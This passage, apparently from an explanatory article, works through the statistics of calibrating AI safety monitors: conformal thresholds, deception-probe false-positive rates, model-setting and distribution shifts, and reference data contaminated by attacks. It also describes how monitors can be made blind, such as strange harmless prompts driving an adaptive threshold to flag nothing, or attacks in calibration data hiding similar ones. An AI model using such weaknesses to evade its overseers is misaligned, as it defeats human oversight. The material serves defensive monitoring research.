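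Gao's wider point concerns datasets with several rows per task. If each row raises a false alarm with probability $p$, and the rows are independent, a task with $n$ rows raises at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If rows raise alarms independently, an alarm rate of 5 percent per row means that at least one row raises an alarm in 22.6 percent of tasks with five rows, 40.1 percent with ten and 64.2 percent with twenty. Independence is a strong assumption, because rows from one task tend to resemble one another. With ten rows, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5 percent, if all the rows always raise alarms together, to 50 percent, if no two ever do. The rate per row alone therefore doesn't determine the rate per task, and measuring it on more rows doesn't help.

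An operator can avoid the problem by scoring each benign calibration task by its highest-scoring row and setting the threshold from those task scores. The conformal guarantee then applies to tasks, even if the rows within a task depend strongly on one another. Calibration tasks must still resemble monitored tasks in length, since a longer task has more chances to reach a high score.

The calibration in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) works roughly by taking the highest token score in each chunk of a conversation and setting the threshold so that at most 1 percent of whole benign conversations trigger an alarm. Kimi K3, a language model used for comparison, flagged only 23 of 3,846 benign conversations, or 0.6 percent. Language models in the study gave whole-number scores, and ties between such scores can leave part of the 1 percent allowance unused.

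Errors also accumulate across classifiers. Li points out that a chain of three decisions, each with an error rate of at most 10 percent, can contain at least one error in up to 30 percent of cases.

### Apollo's 1 percent

A false-positive rate also depends on which benign cases the developer included. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reports that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies by Llama 3.3 70B at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. That false-positive rate was measured on replies to prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions unrelated to deception.

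Apollo Research found that its probe gave much lower scores to Alpaca replies than to replies in the deception tests, and suggested that the probe may partly detect text about deception instead of deception itself. If so, an honest reply in a conversation about lying could be much more likely to cause a false alarm than an honest reply about cooking. Apollo reports one such false alarm, on a model's honest confession that it had deceived someone earlier.

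Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this concern by running two of Apollo's probes on honest text that resembled deception, such as role-play and sarcasm. The probes often had high false-positive rates on it.

The 1 percent figure is about right for an operator whose traffic looks like Alpaca. Suppose 2 percent of benign conversations concern deception, and the probe flags 30 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The overall false positive rate is 1.6 percent. But for a company that uses the probe to audit a model's answers to questions about the model's own honesty, the relevant rate is 30 percent.

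*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a closer comparison for models trained to deny a hidden goal, setting a 2 percent false-alarm threshold on each model's own honest answers about goals it does not have. Three detection methods, including an activation probe, flagged 0.7 to 1.8 percent of those answers and caught a median of 39 to 43 percent of the lies. The lies differ from those in Apollo's tests, so the gap between 96 percent and about 40 percent does not measure the effect of the calibration set.

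The second problem with Apollo's threshold was the unit of calibration. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all the individual token scores in the calibration data. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce the published result only by copying this apparent mistake. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ranked whole replies instead, detection on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

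Because detection fell, the corrected threshold must be higher, so the original was too low to guarantee a rate of 1 percent per reply. Cooney and colleagues do not explain the error, but differences in reply length could produce it. Suppose 98 replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two replies have five tokens each, all scoring 4 in one reply and 5 in the other. The two short replies supply only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, so the 99th percentile of tokens is 0. A threshold of 0 flags both short replies, or 2 percent of all replies. Using the 99th percentile of replies instead raises the threshold to 4, which flags only one. The lower threshold would catch a deceptive reply that scores 3, but the higher one would miss it.

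### Changes to the model's settings

Even if users keep sending the same prompts, an operator can invalidate a threshold by changing how the model runs, for example by quantising it or adjusting its temperature. Quantisation stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature is applied when the model converts raw scores into probabilities, and lowering it makes the top choice more probable.

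In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models under all twelve combinations of three quantisation modes and four temperatures. For each question, a conformal procedure returned a set of answers meant to contain the correct one 90 percent of the time. An answer's nonconformity score was one minus its probability, and the set included every answer whose score was at or below the threshold.

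A change in temperature can break the calibration. Suppose a model's raw scores for two answers are 2 and 0, and the second answer is correct. At a temperature of 2, the correct answer has a probability of 0.27 and a nonconformity score of 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 0.02 and its nonconformity score is 0.98. If calibration at a temperature of 2 gave a threshold of 0.80, the prediction set includes the correct answer at that temperature but omits it at 0.5.

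On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, Doula and Mühlhäuser ran the models with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The prediction sets contained the correct answer 90.2 percent of the time when calibration used the same settings. With the same questions and trained models but other calibration settings, the average fell to 63.9 percent, and to 50.8 percent with the worst settings for each model. The effect was milder on other tasks, and for some models calibrating with other settings made the sets contain the correct answer more often than intended.

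Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or quantisation is enough to cause failures. The evidence on quantisation alone is weaker than this suggests, because in the experiment meant to isolate it, they fixed the temperature only in deployment. By their definition, the calibration settings still ranged over all four temperatures.

These results also concern output probabilities, which temperature changes directly. Temperature does not change the activations for a given text, but it affects which text the model writes and therefore which activations an output monitor receives. Quantisation alters activations, but Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that it hardly affected how well fixed activation probes ranked cases. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9 percent of tests after quantisation, compared with 43 percent after a common kind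 of fine-tuning. AUROC measures only ranking, so an operator still has reason to check the threshold after quantisation.

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate with the deployed settings. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested three models that answered only when they were certain enough. When calibration used the same precision as deployment, their error rates stayed below a 10 percent target at 16, 8 and 4 bits, though one model answered noticeably fewer questions at 4 bits.

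If the settings may change without notice, pooling calibration data from all of them is not enough. On MMLU-Pro, Doula and Mühlhäuser found that a pooled threshold gave only 68.6 percent coverage in the 4-bit, low-temperature setting. Calculating a threshold for each setting and using the highest everywhere restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but produced larger sets of answers. For a monitor, the highest threshold would likewise keep false alarms within the limit under every calibrated setting, but it would miss more attacks under most of them.

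## Reweighting reference data after a distribution shift

Recalibrating a threshold requires benign cases from the monitored population, but an operator may have thousands of labelled cases from last year and very few from this week. Weighted conformal methods reuse the old cases, giving more weight to kinds that have become more common and less to kinds that have become rarer.

Standard reweighting assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label does not. For example, coding sessions might grow from 10 to 50 percent of benign traffic, while any given request remains as harmless or harmful as before.

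### The weighted p-value

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of benign cases in the reference population and $q(x)$ their density in the monitored population. The density ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ is how much more common a case like $x$ has become. In the example, a coding session has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and any other conversation has a ratio of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted conformal p-value uses these ratios in place of simple counts:

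$$p^w(x)=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{c\in C}w(c)\,\mathbf 1\{s(c)\ge s(x)\}}{w(x)+\sum_{c\in C}w(c)}$$

If every weight is 1, the weighted p-value is the ordinary conformal p-value. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change the p-value, so an operator only needs to know the ratio up to a constant factor.

Suppose the calibration set contains 180 short chats and 20 coding sessions. A new reply from a coding session scores below two of the chats and four of the coding sessions. Its ordinary p-value is 7/201, or 0.035, so a monitor with $\alpha=0.05$ flags it. Its weighted p-value is

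$$\frac{5+2(0.56)+4(5)}{5+180(0.56)+20(5)}\approx\frac{26.1}{205}\approx0.13$$

and the monitor passes it. The four coding sessions above it now count for much more, because the calibration set contains too few of them.

The guarantee follows from a small change to the earlier proof for exchangeable cases:

1. Suppose someone reveals the calibration cases and the new benign case together, but hides which one is new.
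2. If case $i$ is the new one, the joint density of the data is $q(x_i)$ times the reference density of every other case. This equals $w(x_i)$ times the product of the reference densities of all $n+1$ cases.
3. That product is the same whichever case is new. The probability that case $i$ is the new one is therefore its share of the total weight.
4. The weighted p-value adds up these shares for all cases that score at least as high as the new one. The cases that would have $p^w\le\alpha$ are the top scorers, and their shares add up to at most $\alpha$.

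A benign case from the monitored population therefore causes an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds only if the ratio exists and is correct. If the reference population contains no coding sessions, reweighting its short chats cannot make them represent coding sessions.

### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting makes a calibration set behave like a smaller one. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

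$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate. If 990 reference cases have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 10, the weights sum to 199 and their squares sum to 1,009.9. The effective sample size of these 1,000 cases is therefore $199^2/1009.9\approx39$. The ten heavy cases have about half of the total weight.

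The loss is clearest in the smallest p-value a new case can get. A new case with a weight of 10 has a p-value of at least 10/209, or 0.048, even if it outscores the whole calibration set. If one of the heavy cases scores higher, the p-value rises to 0.096. At $\alpha=0.05$ the monitor can flag such a case only if it outscores all ten heavy cases and all but four of the light ones, and at $\alpha=0.01$ it can never flag it. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor will miss many attacks of the kind that has become common.

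### When the operator knows the ratio

Lee and colleagues extend their full conformal method to distribution shifts with a known density ratio. In their motivating example, a developer collects benign reference prompts from a sample of users, whose prompts may differ from those of the general public.

The developer can calculate the correct weights if selection depended only on recorded features. If each benign prompt had a known chance of entering the reference set, its weight should be proportional to one divided by that chance. For example, a developer who kept every short conversation and one in ten long ones would give the short ones a weight of 1 and the long ones a weight of 10. The developer can't calculate weights this way if people volunteered for reasons that nobody recorded.

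A weighted p-value is enough to test one prompt. To limit the false discovery rate over a batch, the operator needs something more, because weighted p-values can depend on one another in ways that invalidate the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee. Lee and colleagues therefore use e-values. For a test case with weight $w$ and score $s$, and reference cases with weights $w_i$ and scores $s_i$, the e-value is

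$$e=\frac{w+\sum_i w_i}{w+\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\ge T\}}\quad\text{if } s\ge T,\qquad e=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

The method sets $T$ to the lowest score that keeps the estimated share of false alarms among the test cases above it within the target. The reason $e$ averages at most 1 for a benign case is easiest to see when $T$ is fixed. The case then scores above $T$ with a probability equal to the share of the total weight above $T$, and when it does, $e$ is one divided by that share.

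In a batch of $m$ cases, the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(\alpha k)$, and flags the $k$ cases with the largest e-values. Suppose we use the earlier calibration set of 180 chats and 20 coding sessions, with $m = 20$ outputs and a target of $\alpha = 0.1$. Several replies from coding sessions exceed $T$, but only one reference case does, and it is also a coding session. With weights, each of these replies has an e-value of 205/(5 + 5) = 20.5. Flagging $k$ of them requires an e-value of at least $200/k$, so there must be at least ten such replies. Without weights, each would have an e-value of 201/2 = 100.5, and two would be enough.

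Choosing a separate scoring model for each test case can also break the guarantee when p-values are used. Lee and colleagues construct a small example, with three reference cases and two benign test cases, in which this choice gives a false discovery rate of 60 percent when the target is 50 percent.

They tested the weighted method on synthetic data with a shift they had chosen, so they knew its form. The version they tested includes an extra step that raises some e-values while keeping them valid. With 150 reference cases and a target of 10 percent, it detected substantially more outliers than weighted methods that split the reference data between training and calibration. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the weighted p-values sometimes detected even more outliers, but without the guarantee.

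Their experiment on malicious prompts involved no shift, since all the benign prompts came from the same pool. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 2,000 benign reference prompts and a test batch of 80 benign and 20 malicious prompts. The twelve candidate detectors paired three text-embedding models with Isolation Forests of four sizes. For each test prompt, the method combined the three detectors that looked most powerful. It generally caught more malicious prompts than even the best single detector that split the reference data between training and calibration, and its false discovery rate stayed below every target from 10 to 40 percent. This is good evidence for using all the reference data in both steps, but weighting to correct for an unrepresentative group of users remains untested on real prompts.

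### Estimating the ratio from embeddings

Most operators have to estimate the ratio. A common approach is to train a classifier to distinguish reference cases from current ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a case a probability $\eta$ of being current, the estimated ratio is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. For example, a case with a probability of 0.8 has an estimated ratio of 4.

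In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried reweighting with four models that classify prompts as harmful or harmless: DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. A conformal procedure gave each prompt a set of plausible labels, meant to contain the correct one 90 percent of the time. After a shift, Leong estimated the ratio by logistic regression on the models' embeddings and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

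The estimate failed for every model except DeBERTa. The regression separated the reference prompts from the shifted ones perfectly, so every reference prompt had a near-zero probability of being current and received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights contain no information about the shift, but they give the maximum effective sample size (300 for 300 calibration prompts), so an operator checking only for a low effective sample size would have missed the failure.

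The share of sets containing the correct label still rose by up to 10 points in these cases, at least partly because Leong simplified the formula by giving every new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of its own estimated ratio. When all 300 calibration prompts have a weight of 0.1, their total weight is 30, and the new prompt counts as much as ten of them. To cover 90 percent of the total of 31, the threshold has to cover 27.9 of the 30, which moves it to the 93rd percentile of the calibration scores. This makes the label sets larger without using any information about the new prompts.

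Leong then reduced the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most before estimating the ratio. This test switched to real jailbreak prompts from public collections, a change Leong calls temporal shift. For Llama Guard, the share of sets containing the correct label rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent, while the effective sample size fell from 300 to about 20. For ShieldGemma, the share rose from 69.0 to 89.5 percent, but the collapsed weights had already supplied 7.5 points of that 20.5-point gain. With 128 directions, the estimates for both models collapsed again.

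A control experiment suggests that part of the problem is overfitting. Leong randomly split 500 Text-Moderation embeddings from the same population into two groups, so there was no real difference between them. The regression still classified 94 percent of its training examples correctly, but its AUROC on held-out examples was only 0.53. Each embedding has 768 coordinates, and when there are more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples, even if the labels are random. Testing the classifier on held-out data would reveal this. But DeBERTa's embeddings also have 768 coordinates, and the weights computed from them did not collapse in the same control, so the number of coordinates can't be the whole explanation.

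Perfect separation can also occur because the current cases really don't overlap with the reference cases. The correct ratio is then zero for every reference case, and no reweighting will work. Reducing the embeddings to fewer directions could hide this problem by discarding the directions in which the two groups differ.

The recovery figures are weaker evidence than the collapse. Leong's calibration prompts were all harmless and the prompts after the shift were all harmful. This change isn't covariate shift alone, and no weighting can turn harmless prompts into a sample of harmful ones. A prediction set that contains both labels is always correct, so a method can reach 90 percent just by returning larger sets, and Leong did not measure set size. On the same jailbreak prompts, DeBERTa's sets contained the correct label 98.5 percent of the time after reweighting, well above the target, which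 may mean the method overcorrected.

### An alarm for the shift itself

In Leong's design, reweighting begins when a separate alarm detects a shift. The alarm compares the model's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores and goes off if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Leong ran the alarm on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

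Leong tested it on 800 streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. It went off in every stream, but in 106 of them it went off before the shift or also went off on a matching stream with no shift, so 86.8 percent were valid detections. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

The shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so these results show that the alarm responds to a surge of harmful requests. Like a monitor's overall flag rate, it can't distinguish such a surge from a change in benign traffic. The operator has to tell them apart before recalibrating, because recalibrating during an attack would make the monitor less sensitive.

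The alarm also has a reference population, and it fails in the same way as the monitors when that population is wrong. Leong tested it with DeBERTa on 3,768 benign prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 percent on the original traffic to 23.4 percent on these prompts. Recalibrating on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. Leong had already removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored as probably harmful, including 62 percent of the creative-writing prompts, so the original threshold might have done even worse on unfiltered traffic.

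Leong also tried an alarm based on betting. It keeps a running total that starts at 1. For each new score, it computes a conformal p-value against the reference scores and multiplies the total by $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by about 7.5, while a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. If the p-values are uniform, the multiplier averages 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. A long run of small p-values makes it grow quickly. Leong started a new total at every prompt, kept the latest 50 running and raised an alarm when any of them reached 1,000.

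With the same settings for all four models, this alarm went off in at most 1 percent of streams without a shift, compared with 2.0 to 9.5 percent for the first alarm. However, it was often less sensitive. In one simulation with Llama Guard, where shifted prompts gradually grew to 20 percent of traffic, it detected 13 percent of the shifts, while the first alarm detected 97 percent. Leong measured the low false-alarm rate but does not prove that the bound holds when the same reference scores are reused.

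### A ratio that physicists could estimate

Particle physicists face a similar problem. An unknown particle can show up as an excess of collision events in a narrow range of measured mass, called the signal region. Physicists often estimate the background of ordinary events in that region from the sidebands, the mass ranges on either side. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky (2026) tested whether sideband events can calibrate an anomaly detector for the signal region. They used simulated collisions, so they knew which events were background.

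The detector was a classifier trained on four features to distinguish the signal region from the sidebands. These features vary with mass even among background events, so the background scored slightly higher in the signal region (a mean of 0.292, compared with 0.283 in the sidebands), which was enough to break exchangeability. A threshold set on the sidebands at a nominal 5 percent flagged 8.7 percent of background events in the signal region. A threshold set on other background events from the signal region flagged 4.5 percent.

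More calibration data did not lower the false alarm rate, which was about 8.7 percent with either 100 or 380,000 sideband events. In a count of about 62,000 events, the extra false alarms looked like a discovery at 46 standard deviations.

Araz and Spannowsky then trained a second classifier to distinguish the two regions from the anomaly score alone and converted its output into a density ratio. Weighting by this ratio gave a false-positive rate of 5.0 percent.

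This ratio was easier to estimate than Leong's, partly because it was a function of one number, the score, instead of hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The score is enough because a conformal p-value depends on the data only through the scores. The two groups also overlapped almost completely, and there were tens of thousands of unlabelled events from one and hundreds of thousands from the other. The measured mass showed which region each event came from, and only about 0.6 percent of the events in the signal region were signal. An operator of an AI monitor with heavy traffic and few attacks could estimate a ratio from scores in the same way.

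The drawback is that the estimate uses all events in the signal region, including any signal. A perfectly accurate estimate would give the reweighted sidebands the same score distribution as the signal region. About 5 percent of events in the signal region would then have a p-value below 0.05, whether or not the region contained a signal. In the count of 62,000 events, weighting left 3,116 flagged events, compared with 3,103 expected by chance. The apparent discovery disappeared even though the data contained 377 signal events.

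Araz and Spannowsky measured this loss. When signal made up 1 percent of the signal region, weighting raised the median p-value of signal events from 0.049 to 0.087. At 5 percent, it rose from 0.048 to 0.105. The false-positive rate on background stayed at or below 5 percent even when signal made up 20 percent. The method can still detect a strong enough signal. In a related search across several mass ranges, they compared the number of flags with the number in background-only data, and a signal about twice as strong as the original reached 7.4 standard deviations. An AI monitor that uses an estimated ratio would have the same bias, because a surge of similar attacks would raise the estimated ratio for prompts like them, which would raise those prompts' p-values.

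### Fixed weights and a bound on the damage

Two other methods need no density ratio. Barber and colleagues set out the first in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. The operator chooses weights between 0 and 1 without looking at the data, for example by giving older reference cases less weight, and gives the new case a weight of 1. If the cases are independent and the scoring rule is fixed, their result implies that

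$$\mathrm{FPR}\le\alpha+\frac{2\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the score distribution of reference case $i$ and that of a new benign case.

Suppose an operator has 100 benign cases from each of the last three months, and their distances from current traffic, from newest to oldest, are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30. With equal weights, the bound on extra false alarms is 28 percentage points. Weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.05 lower the bound to about 9 points, but they also cut the effective sample size from 300 to 150. The real excess could be far smaller than either bound.

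The operator doesn't need labels from current traffic, but does need a good idea of which reference cases resemble it most. The distances are usually unknown, so the bound supports giving older cases less weight but doesn't show what the false-positive rate is. It is most useful for gradual change. After a sudden shift, every reference case may be far from current traffic, in which case no fixed weights make the bound small. Similar reasoning applies to estimated ratios. Araz and Spannowsky cite this work for the result that a small error in the reweighted distribution causes only a small loss of validity.

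### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It corrects the threshold after each mistake. For a monitor, let $\alpha$ be the target false-positive rate and $\alpha_t$ the level in use when benign case $t$ arrives. The monitor flags the case if its p-value is at most $\alpha_t$, and then updates the level:

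$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-f_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is 1 if the monitor flagged the case and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.01$, each false alarm lowers the level by 0.0095 and each benign case that passes raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance when one in every 20 benign cases causes a false alarm.

The guarantee takes only a few lines of algebra:

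1. Adding up the updates over $T$ benign cases gives $\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\sum_t(\alpha-f_t)$.
2. The average of $f_t$, which is the actual false-positive rate, is therefore $\alpha+(\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1})/(\gamma T)$.
3. The level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. At or below 0 the monitor flags nothing, so the level rises, and at or above 1 it flags everything, so the level falls. It always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.

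With a starting level of 0.05 and 10,000 benign cases, the false-positive rate must be between 4.0 and 5.1 percent, no matter how the traffic changes.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the monitor could still perform very badly on a given day. Six false alarms in a row push the level from 0.05 to below zero, and the monitor then flags nothing until about 15 more benign cases have passed. An attacker might be able to cause this by first sending a few strange but harmless prompts.

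The method also requires knowing which past cases were benign. Reviewers can learn this for flagged outputs by reading them. The operator could assume that all the others were benign, and the error would be small if missed attacks are rare. For example, if there is one missed attack for every 100 benign cases, the method would settle at a false-positive rate of 5.05 percent instead of 5. Reviewers would still have to read all the flagged outputs, and fairly quickly, because the threshold adjusts only as fast as their verdicts arrive.

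### Labelling a small sample of current traffic

An operator who can label some data might do better to label a random sample of current traffic. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, analyses this option for laboratories that use a model's scores to choose which molecules to test. Molecules that turn out to be useless correspond to a monitor's benign outputs. Calibrating on a random labelled sample from the population being screened controls the false discovery rate without a density ratio, even if the older data come from a very different population.

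The disadvantage is coarse p-values. In one of Choi's examples, a random sample of 100 labelled cases contains 80 benign ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/81. Adding 199 older benign cases lowers it to 1/280, which can allow more detections. But this is safe only if the old and new benign cases have the same score distribution.

Even a small mismatch can greatly raise the false discovery rate. Suppose an operator calibrates on 999 older benign prompts and applies Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10 percent target to a batch of 100,000 prompts. The batch contains 50 attacks and 2,000 harmless prompts of a new kind that score higher than every calibration prompt. Each of the 2,000 has a p-value of 0.001. The limit for the 2,000th-smallest p-value is 0.1 × 2,000/100,000 = 0.002, so the procedure flags them all. Even if it also catches every attack, more than 97 percent of its flags are false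 alarms, although the new prompts add only about 2 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Choi proves that such a mismatch can push the false discovery rate close to 100 percent in large batches, and that the share of unusual cases needed for this is inversely proportional to the size of the calibration set.

Choi also derives a stricter version of the procedure that lets an operator safely pool old and new cases when their scores may differ. It never selects a case that calibration on the new sample alone would leave out, so the older data don't help in that situation.

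## Reference data that contain what the monitor should catch

A random sample of current traffic matches deployment better than a curated set, but someone has to label it because it may contain what the monitor should catch. An operator who skips the labelling, or trusts an automatic filter, may leave undetected attacks in data assumed to be benign, which statisticians call contamination.

Suppose an operator calibrates on 199 recent outputs, and ten of them are undetected attacks. If a new attack scores below all ten, its conformal p-value is at least (1 + 10)/200 = 0.055. The monitor cannot flag it at $\alpha=0.05$, even if the attack scores far above every benign output. Conspicuous attacks in the calibration set can therefore keep the monitor from flagging subtler ones. Collecting more traffic doesn't help if the share of attacks stays the same. With 100 higher-scoring attacks among 1,990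 outputs, the p-value is still at least 101/1,991, or 0.051.

New attacks that resemble the old ones are less affected at first. Suppose every attack outscores every benign output, and a new attack comes from the same population as the ten in the calibration set. The new attack is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven attacks, and the monitor misses it only if it ranks last, which happens 9 percent of the time. With 20 attacks in the calibration set, the monitor misses the new one at 11 of the 21 possible ranks, or 52 percent of the time. The miss rate rises quickly once the share of attacks in the calibration set exceeds $\alpha$, so contamination matters most for strict thresholds.

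### When contamination lowers or raises the false-positive rate

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derive a bound on the false-positive rate when the calibration set contains $n_0$ benign cases and $n_1$ anomalies, $n$ in all. Let $A$ be the average number of those anomalies that score above the threshold. The argument has three steps:

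1. Add the new benign case to the calibration set. At most $\alpha(n+1)$ of the $n+1$ cases can rank high enough for a flag.
2. Anomalies take up about $A$ of these places.
3. The new case is equally likely to be any of the $n_0+1$ benign cases, so its chance of taking one of the remaining places is at most

$$\mathrm{FPR}\le\frac{\alpha(n+1)-A}{n_0+1}$$

This bound is below $\alpha$ whenever more than a share $\alpha$ of the anomalies score above the threshold. Contamination therefore makes the monitor conservative if it is at all good at detecting those anomalies. With ten anomalies among 199 cases and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is zero if all ten score above the threshold and 2.6 percent if five do.

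If none do, the bound rises to 10/190, or 5.3 percent. Even if 40 of the 199 cases were low-scoring anomalies, the bound would be only 6.25 percent. Rare contamination of the calibration set can raise false alarms only slightly, as long as the benign calibration cases come from the monitored population and the operator fixed the scoring rule on separate data.

Araz and Spannowsky give another argument that contamination can make a test too cautious. If anomalies tend to score higher than benign cases, replacing some benign calibration cases with anomalies can only raise the calibration scores. Any new case then gets a higher p-value and is less likely to be flagged. In their simulation with 5 percent contamination, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent flagged only about 0.9 percent of benign cases. They warn that the false-positive rate can exceed its target if the anomalies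 score low or if contamination enters the data used to train the score.

Attacks in the reference set can make a monitor miss new copies of them. Suppose a nearest-neighbour monitor with $k=2$ has three near-identical attacks in its reference set. A new copy's two nearest neighbours will both be very close, so it will score almost zero and no useful threshold will catch it. Copies in the calibration set will also score almost zero, so they will no longer raise the threshold.

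The Mahalanobis distance can be less sensitive to a few bad examples in the reference data. If 95 reference activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and five attacks lie at 10, the combined mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. Including the five attacks lowers the score of a new attack at 10 from 10 to about 4.0, which is still far above the scores of most benign cases.

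### Removing the highest scores without labels

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration cases to remove suspected contamination will probably also remove some unusual benign cases. Losing those lowers the threshold, but similar cases will keep arriving in the monitored traffic.

Suppose again that ten of 199 calibration cases are attacks. Five have the highest scores, and the other five score low. The operator correctly guesses that there are ten attacks and deletes the ten highest-scoring cases, which removes five attacks and the five most unusual benign cases. At $\alpha=0.05$, the false-positive rate is 2.6 percent before the deletion, because attacks have five of the ten highest scores and so raise the threshold. After the deletion, the rate is 7.4 percent. If the operator had labelled the same ten cases and deleted only the five attacks, the rate would have been 4.7 percent.

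Calibrating only on traffic that the current monitor passed has the same effect. If the monitor flags 5 percent of benign cases and the operator resets the threshold to flag 5 percent of the benign cases that passed, the new threshold flags 9.75 percent of all benign cases. Doing this a second time raises the rate to 14.3 percent.

### Labelling only the highest scores

Bashari and colleagues propose a method called Label-Trim for an operator who can afford only $m$ labels:

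1. Score every case in the calibration set.
2. Label the $m$ cases with the highest scores.
3. Delete those that turn out to be anomalies and keep the benign ones.
4. Compute conformal p-values from everything that remains, including the unlabelled cases.

Label-Trim labels high-scoring calibration cases because only anomalies that score above a new case can raise its p-value. However, it doesn't label the new case, so the usual exchangeability argument doesn't apply directly. The proof instead compares Label-Trim with a hypothetical procedure that adds the new case to the calibration set before labelling and has one extra label. That procedure treats all benign cases alike, and its threshold is never higher than Label-Trim's, so Label-Trim's false-positive rate is no higher than that of the hypothetical procedure.

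If $m\le\alpha(n+1)$, this gives

$$\mathrm{FPR}\le\alpha+\frac{1+\alpha n_1'-A'}{n_0+1}$$

where $n_1'$ is the average number of anomalies left in the calibration set and $A'$ is the average number of those above the new threshold. With 2,500 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.02$, the condition allows 50 labels. If 1 percent of the cases are anomalies and the labels find all 25, the bound is 2.04 percent. Anomalies left above the threshold lower the bound, so incomplete cleaning usually leaves the monitor cautious.

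Bashari and colleagues tested the method on three tabular datasets, including card transactions and network traffic, and six image datasets. The image tests are the closest to activation monitoring because the anomaly score comes from activations inside an image classifier. The normal images came from CIFAR-10 and the anomalies from six other datasets. Each calibration set had 3,000 images, and the data used to fit the detector had the same level of contamination as the calibration set.

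The table averages the results over the six image datasets. Each cell gives the number of anomalies caught, relative to the uncleaned calibration set, followed by the false-positive rate. The last row for each target shows what would happen if someone removed every anomaly.

| Target FPR | Calibration set | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Uncleaned | 1.00 / 0.8% | 1.00 / 0.5% | 1.00 / 0.4% |
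| 1% | Highest scores deleted without labels | 1.66 / 1.7% | 2.79 / 2.7% | 4.16 / 3.6% |
| 1% | 50 random cases labelled, the rest discarded | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| 1% | Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.17 / 1.0% | 1.52 / 1.0% | 1.79 / 0.8% |
| 1% | Every anomaly removed | 1.17 / 1.0% | 1.55 / 1.0% | 1.96 / 0.9% |
| 2% | Uncleaned | 1.00 / 1.7% | 1.00 / 1.2% | 1.00 / 0.9% |
| 2% | Highest scores deleted without labels | 1.25 / 2.6% | 1.78 / 3.5% | 2.45 / 4.4% |
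| 2% | 50 random cases labelled, the rest discarded | 0.82 / 1.8% | 0.61 / 1.1% | 0.41 / 0.6% |
| 2% | Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.08 / 2.0% | 1.23 / 1.7% | 1.38 / 1.4% |
| 2% | Every anomaly removed | 1.10 / 2.1% | 1.33 / 2.0% | 1.67 / 2.0% |

Deleting the highest-scoring reference cases without using labels catches the most anomalies, but only by exceeding the false-alarm limit. When 5 percent of the reference data are anomalies and the target false-positive rate is 1 percent, the actual rate is 3.6 percent. This happened even though the experiment deleted exactly as many cases as there were anomalies, a number a real operator wouldn't know.

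At 5 percent contamination, the calibration set contains 150 anomalies, three times as many as labeling could find. Label-Trim still recovers about four fifths of the lost detection at the 1 percent false-positive target, because many of the remaining anomalies score too low to affect the threshold. At the 2 percent target, it recovers a little over half, because the threshold is lower and more of the remaining anomalies affect it. The guarantee doesn't cover the results at the 1 percent target, where it would allow only 30 labels, but the false-positive rate stayed within the target.

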